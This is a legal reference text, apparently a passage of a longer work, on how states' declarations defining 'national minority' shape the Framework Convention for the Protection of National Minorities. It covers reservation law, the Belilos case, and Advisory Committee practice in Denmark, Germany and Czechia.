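When a government equates a treaty term with a term in its own law, anyone with power over the domestic term can change whom the treaty protects in that country. This happened with Scottish Gypsies and Travellers. The Advisory Committee had called their formal exclusion "particularly problematic". Then, in *MacLennan v Gypsy Traveller Education and Information Project*, a claim under domestic discrimination law, a tribunal ruled that they had "ethnic origins" within the meaning of the 1976 Act. In its third opinion, the committee concluded that they "therefore enjoy protection of this Act and of the Framework Convention". The treaty's scope in the UK had grown, although the government had made no new statement about the treaty.

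Parliament can have the same effect. The Equality Act 2010 replaced the 1976 Act in England, Scotland and Wales, and the UK's understanding of "national minority" was then based on the new Act's definition of race. The new Act also allows for amendments that would make caste an aspect of race, which would probably bring caste groups under the convention as well. When the Advisory Committee asked the UK to add caste and language, the 2021 report mentioned a review of hate crime law and did not commit the government to either change.

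The meaning of the treaty term changes only with the part of domestic law that the government has chosen to tie it to. By 2007 Parliament had prohibited religious discrimination at work and legislated against it in services and public functions, and the 2010 Act protects religion or belief alongside race. These laws did not bring Muslims as such under the convention, because the government had tied "national minority" to the definition of race and not to discrimination law in general.

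A borrowed definition can also bring the assumptions of the law it came from. The 1976 Act was mainly about equal treatment, whereas Article 4 of the convention also requires positive measures for minorities where necessary. British officials told the Advisory Committee before its third opinion that equality in UK law meant formal equality, not additional rights for minorities. The committee replied that this was not in line with Article 4.

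Governments can also narrow domestic definitions. In 2015 the UK government changed the definition of "Gypsy" for planning purposes in England to exclude people who had permanently stopped travelling, so councils no longer counted some ethnic Gypsies when assessing how many caravan sites were needed. It restored the earlier definition in December 2023, after losing a case in the Court of Appeal. Neither change affected who had rights under the convention. But if the UK had used the planning definition for the treaty, some people would have lost its protection in 2015 and regained it eight years later.

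The UK gives other parties no formal notice of such changes. North Macedonia sent the depositary a letter when it revised its list of minorities, and Austria's declaration at least identifies the statute that other governments would need to watch. The UK's changes appear only in its periodic reports and the committee's opinions, which can come long afterwards. According to the timetable in the Council of Europe's *United Kingdom*, the first British report after the UK recognised the Cornish arrived eleven months later, and the next was two and a half years overdue. Other governments had little reason to complain about the delay, since their own duties under the convention did not depend on whom the UK protected.

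## What legal force does a declaration that narrows a treaty have?

Unlike the United Kingdom, states such as Estonia and Denmark put their definitions of "national minority" on the treaty record. But a formal statement does not necessarily change a state's obligations. An interpretative declaration leaves them unchanged, while a valid reservation reduces them. An invalid reservation has no effect, and the state will usually still be bound by everything it tried to exclude.

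The Vienna Convention has rules on reservations but none on interpretative declarations, so much of the detail comes from the International Law Commission's Guide (2011). According to its introduction, some guidelines restate rules that apply to every state, while others are recommendations or proposals for how the law should develop. Even the Vienna Convention's twelve-month period for objecting to a reservation may not apply to states that are not parties to it.

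### Reservation or interpretation?

Under guideline 1.3 of the ILC Guide, a statement's classification depends on the legal effect its author intends. Two cases show how judges have looked for that effect when a state and its opponents disagreed about it.

In a 1977 arbitration, the UK and France disagreed about the legal force of a French statement on a seabed treaty. Under the 1958 Convention on the Continental Shelf, neighbouring states that had not agreed on a seabed boundary were to draw it at equal distances from their coasts, unless "special circumstances", which the convention did not define, justified another line. When France joined, it listed areas where it considered that such circumstances existed, including the Bay of Granville near the Channel Islands, and refused to accept an equidistant boundary there. The UK argued that this part of the statement was not a reservation. The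 court disagreed in its decision, reprinted in the United Nations' *Delimitation of the Continental Shelf* (2006). It found that France had gone beyond interpretation, because France would apply the rule only if other states accepted its list, whether or not the list was correct under the treaty.

Frowein and Bank base their own test on this case. If there is doubt about a statement, an interpreter should ask whether the state was unwilling, when it made the statement, to accept any reading other than its own.

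The second case is *Belilos v Switzerland*. According to Legal Anthology's *Belilos v Switzerland (Application No. 10328/83)*, 60 or 70 people marched through Lausanne without permission in April 1981 to demand a youth centre. The police reported Marlène Belilos, a student, for taking part. She denied it, and her former husband testified that he had been with her in a café at the time. The municipal police board believed the police and fined her 120 Swiss francs. She could appeal to the courts, but they had no power to examine the facts fully.

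Belilos complained that this breached Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which guarantees a fair hearing by an independent tribunal. Switzerland relied on an "interpretative declaration" it had made on ratifying the convention in 1974, in which it stated that Article 6 was "intended solely to ensure ultimate control by the judiciary" over officials' decisions. Switzerland argued that, despite its title, the declaration worked as a reservation. Belilos replied that Switzerland had deposited two reservations and two interpretative declarations together, so it must have chosen its words deliberately. The European Commission of Human Rights, which examined complaints before they reached the court, agreed with her on this point.

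The European Court of Human Rights looked beyond the declaration's title to its drafting papers, which showed that the Swiss government had first planned a formal reservation and had always wanted to protect local procedures from a broad reading of Article 6. The court therefore tested the declaration against the convention's rules on reservations. But Oeter (1988) points out in *Die auslegende Erklärung der Schweiz zu Art. 6 Abs. 1 EMRK*, a commentary on the judgment, that the judges never expressly called the declaration a reservation. Judge Pinheiro Farinha agreed with the result but could not accept that the declaration might be read as a reservation (Lexploria, *Case of Belilos v. Switzerland*, 1988).

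The wording of France's statement showed what France would refuse to accept, but the Swiss wording was ambiguous, and the court needed the government's internal papers to establish what Switzerland had intended. Most declarations on "national minority" are only a few sentences long, so an interpreter would probably need similar papers from each country to be sure of its government's intention.

### What an interpretative declaration can do

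Under guideline 4.7.1, an interpretative declaration "does not modify treaty obligations". It states the meaning its author gives the treaty, and an interpreter may consider it along with everything else that bears on the treaty's meaning.

A state that relies on its own interpretation of a treaty does so at its own risk. Pellet (2010) explains in *Fifteenth report on reservations to treaties* that the state remains bound by the treaty whether or not its interpretation is correct. If Estonia's declaration is interpretative, for example, Estonia can rely on it only as long as "national minority" excludes non-citizens. If a competent court decided that the term included some non-citizens, Estonia would have to protect those people despite its declaration.

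International courts have given little independent weight to declarations that narrow a treaty. When Romania joined the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, it declared that uninhabited islands without economic life could not affect the maritime boundaries between mainland coasts. Romania later took a boundary dispute with Ukraine to the International Court of Justice, which held in 2009 that the declaration "as such has no bearing" on its interpretation of the convention. The European Court of Human Rights was more receptive in *Krombach v France* (2001), citing a French declaration that appeals in criminal cases could be limited to points of law. But the judges had already reached that conclusion from other states' practice and their own earlier decisions. Pellet concludes that a declaration can at most confirm a meaning that an interpreter has found by other means.

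A statement carries more weight when a state uses it to acknowledge its own obligations. The International Court of Justice gave "considerable probative value" to such statements in its 1950 opinion on South West Africa, a territory that South Africa administered. This helps to explain why Frowein and Bank consider Germany and Slovenia bound by their promise to apply the Minorities Convention to Roma, even though both states denied that Roma were a national minority. Their reason is that each government made the promise publicly and intended to be bound. So a state can add to its duties by declaration much more easily than it can reduce them.

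If all the other parties approve a declaration, it "may constitute an agreement" on what the treaty means, under guideline 4.7.3. Pellet gives the example of the 1928 Kellogg-Briand Pact, in which states renounced war. The United States declared that the pact left the right of self-defence intact, and all the other contracting states approved. Approval by only some parties is evidence of what those states think, but it does not bind the rest. Switzerland's definition of "national minority" could become an agreed reading of the Minorities Convention only if the other 37 parties all approved it, and many of them have incompatible definitions of their own.

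### Silence and changes of mind

Only Russia has objected to the definitions on the treaty record, through the declaration it made on ratifying. The other parties' silence does not amount to general acceptance, because under guidelines 2.9.8 and 2.9.9 an interpreter may not presume that a state approves of an interpretative declaration, or infer approval from "mere silence". Conduct can show approval only in exceptional cases. This rule is practical, since few foreign ministries have time to answer every statement a depositary sends them.

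By contrast, under guideline 2.8.2, a state accepts a reservation if it raises no objection within twelve months of being notified or by the date it joins the treaty, whichever is later. The other parties' silence about Denmark's declaration, for instance, therefore counts as consent only if the declaration was a reservation, and nobody had classified it when the twelve months ran out.

In *Belilos*, Switzerland tried to benefit from the stricter rule by arguing that the other parties and the Secretary General of the Council of Europe had tacitly accepted its declaration as a reservation, since they had said nothing about it for years. The court replied that their silence did not deprive it of the power to assess the declaration.

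A government may also modify or withdraw an interpretative declaration at any time, unless the treaty provides otherwise. But under guideline 4.7.2, the change may not have its usual effect on interpretation to the extent that other parties have relied on the original declaration. Pellet based this protection on good faith, because a state should not "blow hot and cold" about what a treaty means. His own draft was stricter and would have prevented a state that made a declaration, and any state that had approved it, from invoking a contrary interpretation, whether or not anyone had relied on the declaration.

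North Macedonia's 2004 change of declaration shows how little the reliance rule would help a minority. The new text limited the convention to citizens. A non-citizen from one of the groups named in 1997 might have planned a school or newspaper relying on the earlier text, but guideline 4.7.2 protects only states and international organisations. Another government would find it hard to prove reliance, because its duties were the same under either text.

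The rules would be stricter if the declaration were a reservation. Widening a reservation is treated like making one late, so a single party's opposition within twelve months keeps the original wording in place (guidelines 2.3.1 and 2.3.4). Any other party could then have blocked the citizenship condition, though none seems to have tried. The same rule would have applied to Spain's late statement of 2016.

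### What a reservation can do

A state may make a reservation unless the treaty prohibits it or the reservation is incompatible with the treaty's object and purpose. The negotiators of the Minorities Convention considered a clause limiting reservations but did not adopt one, so only the second restriction applies. Under guideline 3.1.5, a reservation is incompatible if it affects an essential element of the treaty in a way that "impairs the raison d'être of the treaty" (its reason for existing). A reservation must also be worded clearly enough for others to judge whether it is compatible.

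The result can depend on facts outside the reservation's text, as the invented reservation from the beginning of this reference shows. Under it, a republic would not apply the convention to minorities of fewer than 10,000 people. If the republic has six minorities and only one is below that threshold, with 9,000 members, the convention can still protect the other five. If the republic's only minority has 9,000 members, the same reservation leaves nobody to protect.

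Other parties can accept a valid reservation or object to it, but objecting often achieves little. Acceptance changes the treaty between the two states as the reservation provides. If a state objects without refusing treaty relations altogether, the provisions that the reservation concerns do not apply between the two states "to the extent of the reservation" (guideline 4.3.6). A reservation that simply removes an obligation therefore has the same effect whether the other state accepts it or objects in this way. In the continental shelf case, according to *Delimitation and the Anglo-French arbitration*, the UK had objected to the French reservations, as had Canada, the United States, Spain and Yugoslavia. The court held that the rule on equidistance did not apply between the UK and France to the extent of those reservations, so the UK's objection did not restore it.

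An objecting state can also refuse to have the treaty in force between itself and the reserving state. It must clearly state this intention before the treaty would otherwise enter into force between them. Under a human rights treaty, refusing would hardly help the people whom the reservation excludes.

An invalid reservation is void whether or not anyone objects, and one state's acceptance cannot make it valid. The International Law Commission reasoned in a commentary that if acceptance could make such a reservation effective, two states could modify the treaty between themselves in a way that defeats its object and purpose, which Article 41 of the Vienna Convention forbids.

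It is less clear whether a state that made an invalid reservation is still a party, bound by the obligations it tried to avoid, or never validly joined. The court in *Belilos* found the Swiss declaration invalid because the phrase "ultimate control by the judiciary" was too vague to show whether it included control over the facts, and because Switzerland had not attached the required summary of the laws it wanted to protect. The court still held that Switzerland was, "and regards itself as, bound by the Convention". Oeter found that sentence cryptic and complained that the court had hardly discussed the consequences of invalidity, but thought the decision potentially groundbreaking for the law on reservations.

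Guideline 4.5.3 turns the result into a general presumption. A state that makes an invalid reservation is presumed to be a party to the treaty without the benefit of the reservation, unless it has expressed a different intention or there is other evidence of one. The state can announce at any time that it does not intend to be bound without the reservation. If a monitoring body has called the reservation invalid, a state with that intention should announce it within twelve months.

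The effect of an invalid reservation is one of the most disputed parts of the Guide. According to CILJ's *Habemus guidam*, the prevalent view in common law countries seems to be that an invalid reservation keeps a state out of the treaty, because the state never agreed to join without it. In a debate recorded by the United Nations, Giorgio Gaja, a member of the International Law Commission, described a third possibility. He thought that, in practice, other parties may treat the treaty as applying subject to the reservation, valid or not.

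The presumption in the Guide protects individuals better than either alternative, but it can bind a government to duties its parliament never approved. Switzerland chose to stay in the European Convention, and within three weeks of the judgment it sent the Council of Europe a new declaration. This no longer covered criminal cases and stated that judicial control in civil cases could be limited to questions of law. Switzerland also asked its cantons to list the laws concerned. Oeter doubted whether a state could repair an invalid declaration this way after ratifying.

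The outcome also depends on who has the power to decide. Guideline 3.2 allows other parties, courts and monitoring bodies to assess a reservation. A court's assessment binds the parties to a case if the court's judgments are binding, but a monitoring body's assessment has no more legal force than the opinion or report that contains it. The European Court of Human Rights could therefore settle the matter for Switzerland. The Minorities Convention has no court of its own, and the Advisory Committee's task is to assist the Committee of Ministers.

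### Can each state choose whom the convention protects?

All these rules apply only if the treaty has a scope of its own, which a declaration can either describe or reduce. Some lawyers have argued that the Minorities Convention has no such scope, because the negotiators left out a definition of "national minority" and so let each state choose one. On this view, a declaration such as Denmark's would determine who was protected, so it would exclude nobody who was otherwise protected. It could not be a reservation, and the test of object and purpose would not apply to it.

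This view has some support besides the missing definition. Germany and Slovenia both asserted it in their declarations. Frowein and Bank also point to the outline for national reports that the Committee of Ministers adopted in 1998. Its questions cover groups that governments do "not consider" national minorities in substance, and any definition or list in their own law. These questions are easier to explain if governments have some say in which groups count as national minorities.

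Frowein and Bank reject the view for four reasons. First, under another Council of Europe treaty, the European Charter for Regional or Minority Languages, each state specifies the languages to which certain detailed obligations apply, but the Minorities Convention has no such clause. Second, a human rights treaty meant to guarantee minimum protection cannot let the governments it binds choose whom it protects. Third, Article 3 lets people choose whether to be treated as members of a minority, and this right would be worth little if a state could defeat their choice with unreasonable criteria. Fourth, the convention binds all its parties, though most made no declaration defining the term, so its obligations cannot depend on a state's having chosen a group.

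The last of these arguments is the strongest. If a declaration determined the convention's scope in a country, the convention would have no scope in Finland, which never made one. A defender of free choice could reply that Finland chooses whenever it decides how to apply the treaty, but the same duty to apply the treaty in good faith would then limit its choices. The comparison with the languages charter is also persuasive, because it shows how Council of Europe states draft a treaty when they want freedom to choose.

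The arguments from minimum protection and Article 3 prove less because they rule out only an unlimited choice. A state could have some discretion over difficult cases, such as how long a group must have lived in a country, without making the convention pointless. Together, the four arguments refute the claim that each government alone decides, but they don't establish how much discretion it has.

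### When a definition becomes a reservation

Although Frowein and Bank reject free choice, they presume that declarations with narrow definitions are interpretative rather than reservations. They argue that, without evidence to the contrary, one should not assume that a state wanted to limit the treaty. Governments have an ordinary reason to make clear which groups they intend to protect, and in 1999 no declaration seemed to exclude a generally recognised minority.

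They reach the same conclusion about Liechtenstein, Luxembourg and Malta, which declared that they had no national minorities. Malta also made an express reservation to Article 15, on participation in public life, so that the article would give nobody a right to vote or stand for election. That reservation would have been unnecessary if Malta had meant its declaration to exclude everyone from the whole convention.

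The presumption can be overturned. If it later becomes clear that a declaration has excluded a real minority, Frowein and Bank would "most probably" reclassify it as a reservation. They would then treat it as invalid if the exclusion was arbitrary, but only in obvious cases. An invalid reservation would have no effect, and the state would remain a party with its full obligations, as in *Belilos*.

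They suggest several signs of a clear case:

- the state's own law or political practice already recognises the group as a minority;
- a treaty with another country recognises it, as a 1991 treaty between Germany and Poland recognises the German minority in Poland;
- international bodies have treated the group as a national minority and the state has not objected;
- the group meets every condition in the definition that the Parliamentary Assembly proposed in 1993.

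Their plainest example is that Germany would have violated the convention's purpose if it had left its Danish minority out of its declaration after recognising that minority for decades.

The method also shows when an ordinary-looking criterion could be a legal problem. Denmark's reference to the German minority "in South Jutland" would be unlawful if it meant that a member lost all protection by moving to Copenhagen, though Frowein and Bank assume it does not. Slovenia's promise to protect Roma "in accordance with" its own constitution and laws would be an invalid reservation if Roma were in fact a national minority there, because Slovenia could then reduce their rights by changing its legislation. Austria's requirement of a non-German mother tongue would be a problem only if it excluded a real German-speaking minority.

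Citizenship is the most difficult criterion. Frowein and Bank accept it in principle, since the Parliamentary Assembly's definition and the languages charter both refer to it. But they note that a new or restored state could use it to exclude people with long-established links to the territory by refusing to make them citizens. If the refusal was arbitrary, the exclusion may be too. Similarly, no group can have "longstanding ties" with a new state, so they would count ties with the territory instead. Vera, the stateless Russian speaker, could therefore have a claim under the convention despite Estonia's declaration, depending on why she was stateless. Frowein and Bank expressly leave Estonia's case undecided.

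### How well does this approach work?

Presuming that the declarations are interpretative benefits minorities, because a state that has only interpreted the treaty is still bound by all its obligations, and the Advisory Committee is free to disagree with its interpretation. If every declaration were a reservation, the committee would have to respect all the valid ones. The presumption therefore keeps more of the convention in force, but it leaves the meaning of "national minority" unsettled.

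However, it fits some of the declarations poorly. The test from the continental shelf case is whether the state was willing to accept a reading other than its own. Germany declared that it was up to each party to determine the groups, and then determined them. A government that believes it has the right to decide is unlikely to have considered that it might be overruled, which is close to France's position on special circumstances. Frowein and Bank's inference from the absence of an excluded minority is reasonable when there is no other evidence of intention, but here the declaration's wording provides some.

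Another difficulty is that a statement's classification depends on what its author intended when making it, but Frowein and Bank would treat later discoveries about the population as evidence of that intention. A government may have honestly believed that it had listed every minority in the country. If researchers later found another, this would show that the government was mistaken, not that it had meant to limit the treaty. The International Law Commission took a somewhat different approach in 1999, saying that one must analyse a statement's potential and objective effects to determine its purpose. Frowein and Bank objected that the effects of these declarations are ambiguous, since the same text could clarify the convention or narrow it.

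Late reclassification would also cause problems for the other parties. Suppose they had reasonably ignored an interpretative declaration, and evidence emerged ten years later that it was a reservation. Under the twelve-month rule, they would already have accepted it without knowing that it was a reservation. They could avoid this by objecting to every doubtful declaration in case it was a reservation, or by formally stating that they regarded it as one, which the ILC Guide calls "recharacterization". The danger is smaller for arbitrary exclusions, because acceptance cannot make an impermissible reservation valid.

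Limiting invalidity to clear cases gives governments back much of the latitude that the rest of the argument removes. A state does not in theory decide alone whom the convention protects, but in practice its definition will stand unless it excludes a group whose status hardly anyone disputes, and such groups are the least likely to need a legal argument. Frowein and Bank partly make up for this by separating invalidity from monitoring. The Advisory Committee can discuss groups in what they call a "grey area" with a government, and encourage it to apply the convention to them, without first finding its declaration unlawful. The committee relied heavily on such discussions in its later work.

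### Reciprocity

Under guideline 4.2.4, a reservation usually changes the rights and obligations of both the reserving state and every party that has accepted it, in their relations with each other. Suppose a treaty requires states to notify one another of military exercises involving more than 10,000 troops, and one state makes a valid reservation raising its own figure to 20,000. A party that accepts the reservation need not tell that state about an exercise with 15,000 troops. It must still tell all the others, because a reservation does not alter the treaty between the other parties. Each government therefore has a practical reason to hesitate before narrowing a treaty, since it will receive less in return.

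Guideline 4.2.5 makes an exception where the nature of the obligations or the treaty's object and purpose rules out reciprocal application. The duties in the Minorities Convention are of this kind. Germany protects its Danish minority for the sake of that minority's members, whatever Denmark does for Germans in South Jutland. If Denmark's declaration were a reservation that excluded Roma, Germany could not respond by withdrawing the convention's protection from Danes or from its own Roma. The guideline also covers reservations whose content cannot be applied in reverse, such as a limit to South Jutland, a region that only Denmark has.

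Reciprocity therefore provides no check on a narrow definition of "national minority", because the declaring state keeps everything other governments owe it and those governments gain nothing by objecting. Frowein and Bank quote Rosalyn Higgins, a judge at the International Court of Justice, who wrote that there was almost "a collusion to allow penetrating and disturbing reservations to go unchallenged". They conclude that independent experts are better placed than governments to assess reservations to human rights treaties.

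A government is most likely to protest when it feels a connection to the people another state has left out, as Russia did with Russian speakers in the Baltic region. Even then, its protest may have little legal effect. Russia did not specify what should follow from the practice it opposed, and Frowein and Bank doubted that a reservation to a human rights treaty could sensibly be valid towards one party and invalid towards another. Only states and international organisations can object, so the excluded people have no part in the procedure.

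## Did the declarations settle whom the Minorities Convention protects?

Other governments have rarely challenged the declarations on "national minority", so most of the scrutiny has come from the Advisory Committee. It examines each party in cycles of about five years. According to the Council of Europe, the government first sends a report, and members of the committee then visit the country to meet officials and minority organisations. The committee drafts an opinion, and the government can suggest factual corrections, which the committee may reject. After the committee adopts the opinion, the government has four months to comment, and the Council of Europe publishes both texts. The Committee of Ministers ends the cycle with a resolution containing its own recommendations.

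Denmark and Czechia have each completed six cycles. The resulting documents show whether either government or the committee has changed its position on who counts as a national minority.

### The committee's position

In the Council of Europe's 2016 commentary, the committee brought together the approach it had developed since 1998. The committee considers it "incorrect" to let each state alone decide which groups the convention protects, so it reviews that decision as it reviews any other measure for carrying out the convention, such as a law on schools. It asks whether the state chose in good faith and whether the choice creates arbitrary or unjustified distinctions between communities.

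The committee can therefore criticise a declaration without first classifying it as a reservation or an interpretation. It also asks governments to reassess their declarations regularly, because many date from the late 1990s and societies have changed since then.

The committee considers that a state that recognises a minority is acknowledging a group that already exists, so access to rights should not depend on recognition. Recognition often comes late. People first identify themselves as a group, and the rest of society comes to see them as distinct. The state then grants them some rights and may eventually add them to its official list.

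The committee also rejects long residence as a general condition. Only three provisions of the convention refer to areas where minorities have traditionally lived, and the committee infers that the other rights do not depend on how long a group has been in the country. This argument is weaker than it looks, because those provisions limit where members of a minority can use certain rights, not who belongs to a national minority. A government could consistently hold that every national minority is long established and that some of its members have moved away from its traditional area.

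### One article at a time

The committee's practical proposal is that governments should stop asking whether a group is a national minority for all purposes. They should go through the convention article by article and consider who needs each right. The committee sorts the rights by how widely they apply:

- **Everyone in the country.** Article 6 requires states to promote tolerance and to protect all people from discrimination and violence based on their ethnic, cultural, linguistic or religious identity.
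- **Everyone who belongs to a national minority, recognised or not.** These rights include equality, support for minority cultures, access to the media and participation in public life.
- **Members of national minorities who meet extra conditions.** States may limit the use of minority languages with local officials, bilingual place signs, and teaching in or of a minority language to areas where a minority has traditionally lived or lives in substantial numbers.

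Suppose Vera, the invented stateless Russian speaker, lives in Copenhagen. Under Denmark's declaration, she has none of the convention's rights. Under the committee's approach, Denmark would have to protect her from ethnic violence whatever group she belonged to. If Russian speakers in Denmark were a national minority, Denmark would also have to support the conditions they need to preserve their culture, but it might not have to put up street signs in Russian.

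The second of these duties still depends on the undefined term. The committee has deliberately not listed the objective criteria that connect a person to a minority, and says a state should question someone's own choice of identity only in rare cases, such as bad faith. This guidance helps decide whether Vera belongs with other Russian speakers, but not whether Russian speakers in Denmark are a national minority. The article-by-article approach therefore reduces how often the definition matters, but doesn't provide one.

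The convention can also help people who want its rights but not the label. Norway's Sami Parliament did not want the Sami to be considered a national minority, because they are an indigenous people. The committee replied that individual Sami could use the convention's rights without accepting that description.

### Denmark: one named group

Denmark's declaration names only the German minority in South Jutland. In its first opinion, adopted in September 2000, the Advisory Committee said that Denmark could not exclude Greenlanders and Roma from the outset. The committee repeated this in the Council of Europe's *Sixth Opinion on Denmark* (2024), which records no change in the convention's scope in Denmark. Denmark had not responded in its latest report to the committee's recommendations on either group. Officials explained that Denmark had not identified them as national minorities when it ratified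 the convention.

Denmark consulted the governments of Greenland and the Faroe Islands, two self-governing parts of the Danish kingdom. The Faroese government did not ask for the convention to cover Faroese people living in Denmark. Greenland's government said it could not take a position because it had no jurisdiction over Greenlanders living permanently in Denmark. But in November 2023 Greenland's parliament voted 19 to 0 to instruct its government to encourage Denmark to recognise Greenlanders in Denmark as a minority under the convention. About 17,000 people born in Greenland live in Denmark.

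Representatives of Denmark's Jewish community told the committee that they did not want recognition as a national minority, but would welcome protection under particular articles. The committee could not get the views of Roma, because it found no active Roma organisation in the country.

The Government of Denmark (2024) replied that its obligations under the convention concerned only the German minority in South Jutland. It said a national minority is distinguished above all by its "historical, long-term and lasting links" to a country, unlike refugee and immigrant groups in general. That could justify leaving out recent immigrants, but it poorly explains leaving out Greenlanders, whose homeland belongs to the Danish kingdom. The government did not say why their links were insufficient.

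Its reply nevertheless discussed the committee's findings on Greenlanders and Roma. It pointed out that schools had been required to teach about Greenland and the Faroe Islands since the 2023/2024 school year. It also said it did not consider integration policies for specific ethnic groups productive. Five of the committee's ten priority recommendations concerned people the declaration did not cover or the possibility of extending it.

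Neither Denmark nor the committee has changed its position in more than twenty years of dispute. Denmark has kept its declaration and still applies the convention to the same people. It answers questions about Greenlanders and Roma but does not accept that it has any obligations to them under the treaty.

### Germany: four groups and five criteria

Germany's declaration covers Danes, Sorbs, Frisians, and Sinti and Roma, all with German citizenship. In its first opinion, in March 2002, the committee suggested that Germany consider including other groups article by article, in consultation with the people concerned. The Government of Germany's *Comments by the Federal Republic of Germany on the Opinion* (2002) rejected the idea. According to the government, a group is a national minority only if its members:

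- are German nationals;
- have their own language, culture and history;
- want to preserve that identity;
- are traditionally resident in Germany;
- live in traditional settlement areas.

The government argued that no other party had objected to this approach, so the committee had no need to comment on groups that failed any of the criteria. It also asked the Committee of Ministers not to mention the children of migrants in its conclusions.

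The lack of objections proves little, because a state's silence about an interpretative declaration does not count as approval. The criteria also fit awkwardly with one of Germany's own groups, the Sinti and Roma. Elsewhere in the same reply, the government said that they live in all parts of the country, so they can meet the last criterion only if the whole of Germany counts as their traditional settlement area.

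Twenty years later, in the Council of Europe's *Fifth Opinion on Germany* (2022), the committee found that Germany had kept its declaration but relaxed part of its practice. It reported that the authorities applied minority rights to people who identified as Danes, whatever their citizenship, but did not systematically do the same for Sinti and Roma. Roma migrants and refugees did not seem to receive special protection apart from some local projects. The committee welcomed the flexibility towards Danes and asked Germany to extend it to Sinti and Roma.

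Germany's criteria did not settle every claim to recognition. In 2019 representatives of the Yenish, a traditionally travelling people, asked the German government to recognise them. The federal commissioner for national minorities answered that the Yenish did not meet the criteria because they did not identify as a separate ethnic group. Yenish representatives told the committee that they had traditionally lived in Germany, had their own language and culture, and wanted to pass their identity on. The committee thought this description fit Germany's definition well and called for talks on the request.

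Polish representatives also want recognition, but have given priority to more practical demands. A 1991 treaty between Germany and Poland promises support for the language and culture of Germans of Polish descent, and the representatives complained of too little support for Polish teaching. The committee encouraged Germany to keep dealing with such demands article by article and to also consider the request for recognition.

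In its reply, the Government of Germany (2022) called the committee's view of the convention as a flexible instrument "incorrect". The committee had used the same word for the opposite view in 2016. Germany acknowledged that Article 6 has very general wording, but said the article must not displace the rest of the treaty. It also called applying other articles to specific groups of migrants "legally unfounded", and asked the Advisory Committee and the Committee of Ministers to respect the scope Germany had chosen.

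Neither side has changed its position on the principle, although Germany no longer insists that members of the Danish minority be citizens. The committee visited Germany again in January 2026. Its next opinion should appear in early 2027, according to the Council of Europe's *Germany* (2026).

### Czechia: a list that grew

Czechia has never made a declaration about the convention. A 2001 law defines "national minority" without naming any groups, and in practice the authorities rely on the membership of an advisory body, the Government Council for National Minorities. According to the Council of Europe's *Sixth Opinion on Czechia* (2025), the council approved a request from Georgians for representation in July 2024. The change took effect in October, after the government approved the council's revised statute.

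The council now has representatives of 15 minorities, including the Vietnamese, a community of immigrant origin that would probably not meet Denmark's test of historical links. The committee had earlier welcomed Czechia's extension of minority rights to some non-citizens, even though citizenship was still officially a condition.

A minority with a place on the council must still meet population thresholds for some rights. It can have bilingual place signs in a municipality only if its members make up at least 10 per cent of the Czech citizens permanently resident there. The same threshold applies to municipal committees for national minorities, and a 5 per cent threshold applies to regional committees. In the 2021 census, only the Polish minority reached 10 per cent in any municipality, and no minority reached 5 per cent in any region. Almost a third of respondents did not state an ethnic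 affiliation, which makes both thresholds harder to reach.

The committee urged Czechia to make these rules more flexible and reminded the government to use objective criteria and a transparent procedure when deciding which groups to include. The contents list of the Czech government's *Commentary on the Sixth Opinion* has no heading on scope and goes from a summary to Article 4. The main disagreement in Czechia is now about what minorities can claim, while in Denmark and Germany it is still about which groups count as minorities.

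Czechia had no declaration to change, but it widened its practice. This is hard to credit to the committee, because the latest addition followed a request from Georgians themselves. The change was also easy, since the government only had to approve a new statute for one of its own advisory bodies.

### Would a wider convention be a weaker one?

Some minority organisations share the governments' doubts about a wider scope. One is FUEN, a federation of more than 100 organisations representing minorities in Europe. Its president, Loránt Vincze, spoke when the committee presented its commentary in October 2016. According to FUEN's *The Framework Convention should not move away from the original aim* (2016), he supported most of the commentary but thought its focus had moved away from the survival of traditional minorities, which still faced assimilation and falling numbers.

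Vincze agreed that arbitrary distinctions were wrong. But he argued that length of residence, citizenship, territory and numbers "do matter", because a newly arrived group is in a different position from a community that has developed over centuries. Some of these communities are older than the states in which they are now minorities. He also defended separate minority-language schools, which he thought the committee saw too much as a source of division.

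The committee's approach partly answers this objection. A newly arrived group would not automatically receive bilingual signs or schooling in its own language, because the convention allows extra conditions for those rights. But FUEN also worried about political attention, and a government could still spread the same staff and money over more groups.

Czechia provides some evidence for that concern. The committee found that the Czech council for national minorities, with 15 groups and very few staff, could not give each group as much attention as a separate council gives to Roma. Overall funding for minority cultures had also fallen. The committee's opinion does not attribute either problem to the admission of new groups, so the evidence is only suggestive. Denmark has never widened its scope, so its experience provides no evidence on whether doing so would weaken protection.

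In 2002 Germany made a related argument, that applying the convention article by article would "dilute" the protection of national minorities and create first-class minorities with all the rights and second-class minorities with only a few. This was a serious challenge to the committee's approach, because the committee also opposes hierarchies between minorities. It answers that access should vary with the nature of each right and not with a group's official rank.

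A government could still misuse this flexibility by giving an unpopular group only the least burdensome rights. But without it, groups such as the Yenish would have only the rights that apply to everyone, so even a few additional rights would improve their position. Denmark's Jewish community would prefer partial protection to recognition as a national minority.

At its 2024 congress, FUEN (2024) adopted a resolution calling for a new European legal framework for long-established minorities.

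### Opinions from 2025 and 2026

According to the Council of Europe, new opinions on Czechia, Malta, Cyprus and Spain appeared in November 2025. Opinions on Portugal, Hungary and Italy followed between February and May 2026. The committee adopted three more opinions, on Croatia, Slovakia and Ukraine, in May.

Eurac Research's *Council of Europe Recap* reports that the committee welcomed Cyprus's decision to extend the convention to Cyprus Roma, article by article. Cypriot law recognises Armenians, Latins and Maronites as "religious groups", but not Roma. In Portugal, by contrast, the convention still applies only to Roma with Portuguese citizenship, although immigration has made the population more diverse, as European Interest's *Portugal must do more for Roma population's inclusion* reports.

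Portugal and the United Kingdom, like Czechia, have no declaration on the treaty record. Portugal still interprets the convention narrowly, while the United Kingdom has widened its application of it. A government that is open to including new groups may also be less likely to make a declaration. The difference between Czechia and Denmark therefore does not prove that Denmark's declaration caused its narrow practice.

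The Advisory Committee has published six opinions each on Malta and Spain, although both have said they have no national minorities. It can use Article 6 to examine discrimination and integration in such countries because that article protects everyone. The Committee of Ministers adopted resolutions on Malta and Spain in January 2026. Its earlier resolutions on Denmark, Germany and Malta had also taken up wider questions of integration or discrimination. Through the Committee of Ministers, governments have therefore supported part of the Advisory Committee's approach, even though some reject it when it applies to them.

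Russia was the only party to protest against the definitions in a declaration, and it no longer takes part in this process. Verdragenbank dates Russia's notice of withdrawal to 3 January 2024. Russia's membership of the Council of Europe had already ended in 2022, after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and nothing in the treaty record connects its withdrawal to the dispute over definitions.

### The four tests after nearly three decades

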